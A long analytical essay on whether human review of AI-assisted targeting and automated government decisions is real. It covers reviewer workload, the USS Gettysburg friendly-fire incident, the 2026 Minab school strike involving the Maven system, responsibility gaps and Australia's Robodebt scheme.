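Suppose a proper check takes two hours, because the reviewer has to open the original intelligence, find out what the building is used for now and look for civilians. The same 1,000 proposals then need 2,000 hours, or about 167 shifts. Twenty reviewers can properly check 120 in one shift. If the reviewers are gates, the other 880 proposals wait. If they are switches, the 880 go ahead unexamined, and at an error rate of 5 per cent, 44 of those are wrong.

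In general, *N* proposals that each need *t* hours of checking require

*N* × *t* ≤ *S* × *h*,

where *S* is the number of reviewers and *h* is the hours each one works. An organisation that can't meet this condition could hire more reviewers, but that takes money. It could propose fewer targets, but then a commander has to accept fewer strikes. Checks can get shorter without anybody deciding that they should, so *t* is probably what gives way.

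*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a hypothetical operator who has less time to check a model's output before approving a strike on a vessel. She has time to read the model's 94 per cent confidence score, but not to ask what the remaining six per cent contains. She also can't find out whether the radio signal that the model linked to the vessel came from it.

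Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI is taking a greater part in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. The commission's record includes Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), issued in June, in which Amnesty and other groups ask companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

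American commanders instead distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. This distinction doesn't resolve the witnesses' concern, because an operator with 2.4 minutes per target can formally control every strike and still have no time to find a mistake.

Faster software doesn't have to make checks less thorough. Just Security acknowledges that AI's speed could help reduce civilian harm, even as it reduces the time for review. If software gathered the documents for a two-hour check and cut it to 30 minutes, the same twenty reviewers could properly examine 480 targets a day instead of 120. The commander would then have to limit proposals to 480 a day, even though the system could supply 1,000.

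### When an agency runs out of reviewers

Civilian agencies face the same problem with fewer staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back.

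Rojas's conditions were that the agents have "minimal privileges" and that the agency first analyse its networks, put a buffer zone between them and the outside, and set up continuous monitoring. For IT work, which Rojas seems to have had in mind, this is a reasonable trade. If an agent can touch only one server and the agency keeps backups, staff can repair most mistakes the next morning. It would be a poor trade for detention, because staff can't undo the engineer's night in custody.

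Officials from other agencies at the same conference described different approaches:

- Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favours keeping humans in the loop.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only selected models, so that it can trust what they produce, and monitors them continuously.
- The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure through which it can apply its policies and data rules to AI tools.
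- The State Department teaches new diplomats how to use AI and how not to.
- The Library of Congress gives AI experiments a lot of staff support, and often gets more proposals than it can take on.

Most of these measures may reduce errors, but they don't give anyone time to catch the rest. The Library comes closest to actually satisfying the inequality, because it seems to limit *N* when it runs out of staff. However, benefit claims and border queues usually can't be delayed the way a library experiment can.

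Monitoring also needs staff who can read the warnings and have the authority to act on them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, by February 2026, the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts for that work. Congress's auditors found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The vacancies leave fewer people to find out whether the checks on targets work, but they don't mean that a particular target went unchecked, because the office doesn't review individual strikes.

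### "Stop shooting at us"

Having enough people to intervene doesn't ensure that they will. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, and several people who were in a position to prevent it failed to intervene. The ship ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, using a later version of the Aegis system that the USS Vincennes carried. Aegis is highly automated, but the captain decided to fire, and the Navy hasn't blamed AI.

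The carrier's jets had been attacking the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Several F/A-18 Super Hornets were still on their way back, but some of the Gettysburg's crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* gives the timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), the ship fired two missiles at two jets. One missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

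The captain could have withheld approval, but had poor information about what was happening. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft was faulty, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over without knowing about the fault, so the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Even so, the investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain.

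The captain's team could have challenged the identification. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs or didn't voice concerns, and relied too much on the ship's technology. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that subordinates didn't press their objections hard enough.

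Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* gives a possible example, though it is a blog post and therefore weaker evidence. One operator on the Gettysburg reportedly recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer system. If this is right, the captain didn't hear the correct identification even though someone in the room had made it and reported it through an official channel.

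Others outside the ship noticed signs of a mistake. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on something the crews had labelled an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but the battle watch captain, a senior officer on duty, gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The War Zone adds that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

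The five minutes are the best-known part of the story, but only a very quick order could have made a difference. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, so an immediate order might have prevented the second launch, and one given after two minutes could have protected only the third jet. The wording would also have mattered, because in American air defence "cease fire" lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" requires the crew to stop them from hitting if technically possible.

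The aircrew had the best information. They saw the missile rise and assumed it was chasing a drone. By the time they saw it turn toward them, they could only decide when to eject.

Somebody could have intervened much earlier, because key systems had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A senior commander could have required a second confirmation before the Gettysburg fired at anything near the carrier's landing route, or assigned air defence to another ship. Either choice might have been dangerous during a missile attack. But Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote afterwards that he had "failed to effectively assess the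 total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

The Navy says it has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an identification problem that affected other ships too. It has also started 15 training initiatives. Better identification would have helped everyone involved, while a faster cease-fire order would have helped two aircraft at most.

### Deciding before the attack

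If people can't reliably stop a mistake within a minute, perhaps they should make the decision in advance. This is pre-delegation, in which an authorised person approves a class of actions and the system then acts without asking about each one. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Some attacks move faster than a person can review the response.
2. In those cases, waiting for review does more harm than acting on an occasional false alarm.
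3. The system can recognise such attacks reliably enough.
4. A person with authority can properly accept the risk for a whole class of cases.
5. Opponents won't slow down to let people keep up.

The first premise is plainly true of missiles. A missile flying at 280 metres a second covers 28 kilometres in 100 seconds, and a defending crew needs some of that time for its own missile to reach it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief extends the point to cyber defence, citing the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average was about a year in 2021 and a month in 2025, and fell below a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028.

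These figures slightly overstate the problem for any single agency, because they measure the time to the first attack anywhere in the world, which may hit someone else. A hurried repair can also break the system it was meant to protect. Still, an agency that takes three weeks to approve a repair is too slow when attackers need a day.

The second premise depends on the particular action. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *c* the share of false alarms that a reviewer would catch, *H* the harm of acting on a false alarm, and *D* the extra harm that the delay causes when the attack is real. Assume that the reviewer never rejects a real alarm. Review is worth the wait if

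(1 − *p*) × *c* × *H* > *p* × *D*.

Suppose a system can disconnect computers that may be infected. 20 per cent of its alarms are real, and a reviewer would catch 80 per cent of the false ones. A needless disconnection does 2 units of harm, while waiting for review when the infection is real does 50 because the infection spreads. Review before disconnection would prevent an average of 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28, units of harm per alarm, but would cause 0.2 × 50, or 10. The system should therefore disconnect the computer first, and a reviewer should check afterwards.

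Now suppose a system proposes bombing a building. It is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer would catch only 40 per cent of its mistakes. Bombing the wrong building does 100 units of harm. The right building will still be there in two hours, so delaying a correct strike does only 1 unit. On average, review prevents 4 units of harm per proposal (0.1 × 0.4 × 100) and adds 0.9 through delay (0.9 × 1). So a person should check the more accurate system and leave the less accurate one to act alone. The numbers are invented, but they show why accuracy alone is a bad reason to remove the reviewer.

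Ship defence is harder because *H* and *D* are both very large. The answer then depends mainly on whether the ship can tell a missile from a jet, which brings in the third premise. The Gettysburg couldn't, and a system with advance permission to fire at anything labelled a missile would have fired at the same two jets, and perhaps at the third. The Cipher Brief concedes that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems doesn't exist yet.

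The fourth premise holds under the conditions that apply to anyone who sets a threshold. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, by NSCAI, a commission that advised Congress on AI, endorses the continued use of autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator authorises their use and the weapons are properly designed and tested. Here too, the authorisation may not cover a model that developers have since changed.

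Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy, since AI can process information faster than any human team. But it objects to proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to cities and ground combat, using models whose behaviour in unfamiliar conditions nobody can reliably predict. There are many more innocent explanations for a man carrying a long metal tube down a street than for an object diving toward a warship at high speed.

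The fifth premise is weaker than its supporters suggest. An attacker's speed matters directly to a defender, whatever the attacker's ethics, but the side choosing targets in an attack can often set its own pace. Copying an opponent that bombs 1,000 buildings a day with little checking may not protect anyone. The Cipher Brief itself says only that adversaries "may not" accept the limits of human speed.

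Automatic responses can also provoke each other. Rajan and Badman (2025), neuroscientists at Harvard Medical School, list unanticipated escalation among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, along with unreliability in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker human oversight. If two countries both let their systems return fire automatically, one false alarm could lead to several exchanges before either government has alerted its defence minister. Automatically attacking the computer that an intrusion seems to come from also risks escalation, unlike repairing one's own software. That computer may belong to a hospital and have been hijacked by the real attacker.

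The argument therefore works best for defensive actions that are urgent and easy to undo. It doesn't support Rojas's proposal, which has a different basis. Adding people to a missile crew won't give it another ten minutes, but an agency that has lost its reviewers can hire more or run fewer systems.

### Permission with limits

Many positions lie between approving every action and letting the system loose. The Cipher Brief would sort actions by whether their effects are reversible, contained and narrow. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons' use. Applied to a ship, such limits might look like this:

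| Limit | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The system may fire only within 10 km of the ship, and never along the carrier's landing route | An enemy could fly along the landing route |
| Duration | Permission expires after two hours | A busy officer may renew it without thinking |
| Type of target | Only objects flying at missile speed | Slow drones get through |
| Number | A person must renew permission after two shots | A third missile may arrive during the renewal |
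| Condition of equipment | Permission ends when the identification system fails | The ship loses its fastest defence exactly when it sees worst |

Every limit removes some protection, and an enemy who learns the rules will look for the gaps. For the Gettysburg, the limits on place and equipment seem the most useful, since the friendly jets were coming in to land and the identification system was broken. The equipment limit would work only if the watch team knew about the fault, and the new shift didn't. So the ship would need to detect the failure automatically, or the departing shift would have to report it aloud.

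A commander can also authorise operators in advance to stop an attack. Normally, an operator who recognises a friendly jet has to persuade the captain in time. With this authority, any operator's report of "friendly" would immediately block fire on that contact until the captain explicitly ordered it to resume. The stuck button press could then have saved the jet, if the ship had sent it straight to the weapons instead of through the same faulty queue.

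A mistaken call of "friendly" could delay the defence against a real missile. A crew could estimate how often this would happen by running recorded attacks through a simulator, with a few friendly aircraft mixed in. In the same runs, it could measure how many seconds pass between the first spoken objection and the weapons stopping.

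## Who answers for an approved mistake

Suppose nobody stops the flight and the agency expels the engineer. Months later, the engineer's lawyer finds the hotel's number in the call records, and a judge asks who made the mistake. The official who signed had seen one page. The analyst had forwarded a case that scored 83, the manager had never heard of the engineer, and the developers had built the model the agency ordered. Each of them can truthfully say that somebody else knew more or could have done more.

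Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed in cases like this, and they call this a responsibility gap. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that the blame will fall on whoever was closest to the machine.

### Why nobody might be to blame

Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. People normally blame a machine's maker or user for what it does. Matthias argued that this is unfair if neither can predict its behaviour, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He held that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies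 shouldn't use weapons if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.

Both were writing about machines that act alone. Adapted to outputs that a person approves, the argument looks like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The operator can refuse an output, but doesn't know how the system produced it.
3. The commander can decide not to use the system, but doesn't know which of its outputs will be wrong.
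4. The developer knows how the system works, but doesn't control how an army or agency uses it.
5. The system itself can't deserve blame, because punishment would mean nothing to it.
6. So nobody deserves blame.

A person can be to blame for harm they didn't know they would cause. A driver who turns without looking is to blame for hitting a cyclist they never saw, because they could have looked. People also don't need to foresee the particular harm. If a system used in detention decisions is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 people, an official who knows this rate can foresee wrongful detentions without knowing who will be wrongly detained.

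Operators know when they have no time to check an output. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced could have said that this wasn't enough. But refusing to keep up can end a career in wartime, and a replacement may approve the same list the next day. The operator therefore seems to deserve some blame, though less than whoever set the pace.

For commanders, the usual reply is command responsibility, the legal doctrine that military commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and didn't act. An American military commission used it after the Second World War to convict the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. The doctrine is useful against the first step because commanders can be guilty over crimes they should have known about, even if they didn't. But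 it doesn't close the gap by itself, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a scoring model can't commit one.

A better reply is that people have a duty not to deploy what they can't oversee. A commander who orders strikes on 1,000 targets, with enough reviewers to check 120 properly, knows both numbers and can change either. The commander can be blamed for that decision whichever target turns out to be wrong. Sparrow could answer that some commanders will test the system, hire enough reviewers and still kill the wrong people. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, but the same is true when a careful surgeon's patient dies, and few people conclude that surgery is unjust. A responsibility gap may remain, but it is much smaller than the one in Sparrow's argument.

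Developers also have more control than the argument implies, since they can display the age of the data next to every recommendation or refuse a sale. Sparrow thought a developer who warns customers about a weapon's errors passes the responsibility to those who use it anyway. That sounds right, but it means someone is still responsible. US law is more lenient toward developers. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points out that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, which leaves taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians to bear the consequences of defects.

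An organisation may have had both knowledge and control even if no single person in it had both. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Suppose six people handle a file, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing a mistake if they take care. If all six take care, the mistake gets through one time in 64. If none does, it gets through every time, and each can still say that five others might have caught it. The fact that all six can use this excuse is a good reason not to accept it from any of them.

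### The nearest person

Elish calls the opposite danger the moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how this can happen even when the operator was at fault. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who investigators found had been looking at a phone.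 The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Trying to close a responsibility gap can create a crumple zone. An agency that worries about having nobody to blame may require a named official to sign every order. If the official gets only one page about each order and no time to review it, the official will be the wrong person to blame for a mistake.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars (2026) also counts at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media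 reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Several legal commentaries, including the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), use a figure of at least 175.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American databases still listed it as a Guards facility. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains from Bloomberg's reporting that the change was visible from above because the school had a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing it from the base.

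An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years late, and congressional auditors had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

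The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. In the legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) says the site had been a school for at least ten years. If both are right, even the old images showed a school, and a newer image might not have helped unless someone compared it with an earlier one or asked what the building was.

The military had at least two chances to question the target. The first was target vetting, an optional step that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the war, used it. Reviewers also normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran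 school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something seems odd, they can have software compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established that anyone requested this comparison at Minab.

The most serious allegation comes from CNN's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, who say that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

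The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes, then recommended the site for the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources as reported by EconoTimes. They also say that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Decoder reports that Maven made roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. If both figures are accurate, commanders can't have rejected many suggestions, unless a good share of the targets came from other lists.

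The Decoder attributes the suggestions to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is part of Maven. Defense One (2026) warns against describing Maven as a Claude-based system, and Albergotti says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents. It is therefore unclear which component put the school on the list, or whether Claude was involved.

Bloomberg reported that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had shrunk from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force.

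Finally, somebody approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was his assessment and not a finding. None of these accounts includes the person's name or how long they looked at the target.

### People or software

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence and build target lists. They said the compound was a fixed target that the military had chosen in advance, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving ones. AI might have prevented the mistake, since an internet search would have turned up the school and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Sources for The Washington Post (2026) also suspected an error on the target list. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the New York Times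 reported that an internal inquiry had found that the technology did not cause the misidentification and had called it a common "human error in wartime".

People involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that the military had relied heavily on AI. They may have seen more evidence than anyone had in March. But all these sources are anonymous, and some may have an interest in what gets blamed. People who work on Maven would probably prefer to blame the database, and people who approved Maven's recommendations might prefer to blame Maven.

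The two accounts are mostly compatible. People misclassified the school, or failed to correct the record, and Maven passed the error on. Orenstein suggests that the AI may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it the appearance of analytical confidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that the AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions faster, with fewer opportunities to verify it.

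Outdated records can lead to deaths even when no AI is involved. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an old map. Such mistakes happen more often when an air force strikes more targets each day. If 2 per cent of a target database is out of date and nobody checks it, an air force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit about one wrong building a day, while one that strikes 1,000 will hit about 20.

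The disagreement is about whether Maven made any difference to this school. It made little if the reviewers would have accepted the old label anyway, as Albergotti's sources imply, but a lot if they accepted it because Maven had recommended the site or because its pace left them no time to open other files. Investigators could find out by asking the reviewers and checking which files they opened.

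### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

The reported facts can be set against the two things that blame is supposed to require.

| Who | What they reportedly or probably knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Record it, but apparently not where commanders would look |
| Managers of the database | Entries were old, and some tools had no link to it | Link the tools, or have staff re-enter the notes |
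| Maven's developers | Maven drew on existing military records | Display the age of the data and flag conflicts |
| Reviewers before the strike | The official label said Revolutionary Guards | Ask for newer images or search for the address |
| Senior commanders | Warnings said the intelligence was severely out of date | Delay the strike, vet the target or drop it |
| The Pentagon's leaders | The civilian protection staff had shrunk | Keep the specialists |

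If CNN's sources are right, the responsibility gap argument doesn't apply to the senior commanders. They didn't know the building was a school, but they knew the intelligence was badly out of date and had the authority to wait. Such warnings may have been common, since target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. If half of all targets carry a warning, a commander can't tell from it which ones to worry about, but that is a reason to strike fewer targets on the first day, not to ignore the warnings. Weapons and troops might have left the base during a delay, but the buildings would still have been there two days later.

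Blame could also depend on what happened after the first missile. Orenstein, writing in March, described three strikes and said that after the first, the school was phoning parents to say that children had survived and were sheltering inside. The UN mission later reported two missiles. If an officer learned what the first missile had hit while there was still time to stop another, not knowing about the old database entry would no longer excuse them.

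Elish's idea doesn't fit Minab well either, at least so far. Albergotti's sources blamed thousands of analysts, and a group that large can't really be punished. The Belgrade embassy bombing comes closer, because the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

Minab is much better evidence that nobody has had to answer for the mistake than that nobody deserves blame. AP (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Within a week, according to Cohen, analysts had completed two stages of damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources say that leaders didn't want a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the head of the Defense Intelligence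 Agency lost his job. But a US official told Cohen that a separate investigation had replaced the third stage.

A general from outside Central Command ran that investigation and submitted a report in April. In May, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor reports that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

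The official who spoke to Cohen said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That is plausible, and it also describes the problem of many hands well. But the Pentagon could have published an unclassified account of the 48 hours before the strike while it kept studying the previous decade.

### What a court could do

Orenstein distinguishes violating the laws of war from committing a war crime. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify a target. The attack was unlawful if they didn't take reasonable steps to do so, even if they all honestly believed the school was a naval base. A war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and Orenstein doubts that anyone had them. The United States hasn't joined that court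 in any case.

Orenstein also thinks command responsibility would probably fail. That seems right, because a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime only if the subordinate committed one, and an honest reviewer working from a bad database probably didn't. Orenstein's own reason is that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. But the treaty applies that standard to civilian superiors, and for military commanders it is enough that they should have known.

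The more likely charge is dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty to check or update the data, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school. Orenstein says this offence covers only uniformed personnel. That would leave out civilian analysts, Palantir's engineers and the Pentagon's political leaders, some of whom could have prevented the strike. Junior officers are the easiest to charge, because they usually have the duty to check a particular file. A prosecution could therefore create the crumple zone that has been missing so far, with junior officers taking the blame for a wider failure.

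The UN mission went further than Orenstein. According to EconoTimes, it saw reasonable grounds to treat the attack as a war crime because the missiles were aimed at a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The mission and Orenstein may also disagree about recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a reckless attack may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school. A 2003 ruling by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gives this argument some support, since it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" can include doing so recklessly. Orenstein wrote before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, which would be evidence of recklessness if a court could confirm them.

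Crootof accepts the high bar for war crimes but objects that it leaves out accidents, whose victims have no remedy under international or domestic law. She proposes a mechanism for compensating civilians. Compensation also answers part of Matthias's worry, because a government can owe money for a harm even if nobody was at fault. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The Pentagon could pay the families at Minab before it finishes working out which of its databases failed, but it would have to admit that the missiles were American. So far, Cooper has said only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

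### When AI checks the AI

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Some defence officials still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly mistakes.

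An automatic check could help reviewers find most outdated targets in much less time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are out of date, and the software flags 16 of them along with 98 of the 980 current ones. At two hours per target, reviewing the 114 flagged targets would take 228 hours, or 19 twelve-hour shifts. Reviewing all 1,000 would take about 167 shifts. But four outdated targets would remain among the 886 that the software didn't flag.

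If a commander strikes one of the 16 flagged targets without a review, the flag makes the commander more responsible, because it removes the excuse of not knowing. Blame is harder to assign for the four targets that the second piece of software failed to flag. A reviewer who was told to look only at flagged targets has a fair excuse. Any blame belongs to whoever decided that the other targets needed no human review, not to the software, and it depends on whether that person had tested the software and knew roughly how much it would miss. The danger is that everyone will come to treat "the system didn't flag it" as a complete answer.

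The military had warnings before Minab, and CNN's sources say commanders bypassed them. More warnings won't help much if they stay easy to bypass. Central Command could require anyone who overrides a warning to enter their name and a reason. That would take a minute for one target, and it might make a commander reconsider before overriding the warnings on several hundred.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. A reviewer might find a school on one day's list and remove it, but the uncorrected database entry could produce the same recommendation the next month. Someone needs to be assigned to correct the entry by a set deadline.

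Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. He said militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. The changes to Maven suggest these features were possible all along, so it is harder for the people who ordered the system to blame its limits.

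### How Australia traced Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, shows that investigators can trace responsibility even when no official approved the individual cases. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared welfare payments with annual tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lose their job and claim unemployment benefit. Averaging made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefit, so the government demanded money back.

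Staff had previously treated income averages as a clue and then checked with employers. Robodebt largely dropped that step and left people to prove they owed nothing. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

A royal commission, an independent public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and that the proposal sent to the cabinet left out the need for new legislation. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. The commission criticised senior officials by name and referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times.

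The commission found people who had chosen Robodebt's method, ignored doubts about it and kept it going, although no official had decided that a particular person owed a particular sum. Because nobody made those individual decisions, a supporter of the responsibility gap could easily have described Robodebt as a harm that nobody chose. Finding people responsible took years and didn't mean that they faced severe consequences.

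It could do so largely because they had left a written trail. Even the gaps in that trail were informative, such as the department never finalising the advice an outside law firm drafted in 2018 that averaging was unlawful. A comparable trail may well exist for Minab, but according to Cohen's sources, Central Command has let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews.

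### What to write down

An approver's name is not enough to establish who is to blame for a mistake. Suppose two officers each approve a strike on a school, and the military has stored what was on their screens. The first saw the label "Revolutionary Guards naval facility" and an undated picture, had 40 more targets waiting, and approved the strike after 20 seconds. The second had 40 minutes, opened a note saying the building was now a school, and approved the strike anyway. Their signatures look the same in the file, but most of the blame in the first case belongs to whoever hid the date and set the pace, while in the second it belongs mainly to the officer.

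To tell such cases apart, investigators would need:

- a copy of what the system showed, including the age of each source and any warnings;
- the time at which the reviewer opened and closed each file, and how many cases were waiting;
- the choices the reviewer had, such as asking for a delay;
- the name of the person who approved the action, and the order that gave them the authority;
- the name of anyone who bypassed a warning or skipped a check, with their reason;
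- the version of the model and of the data.

The copy has to be made at the time of the decision. Developers have changed Maven dozens of times since February, so the school's file might now show warnings that the reviewers never had.

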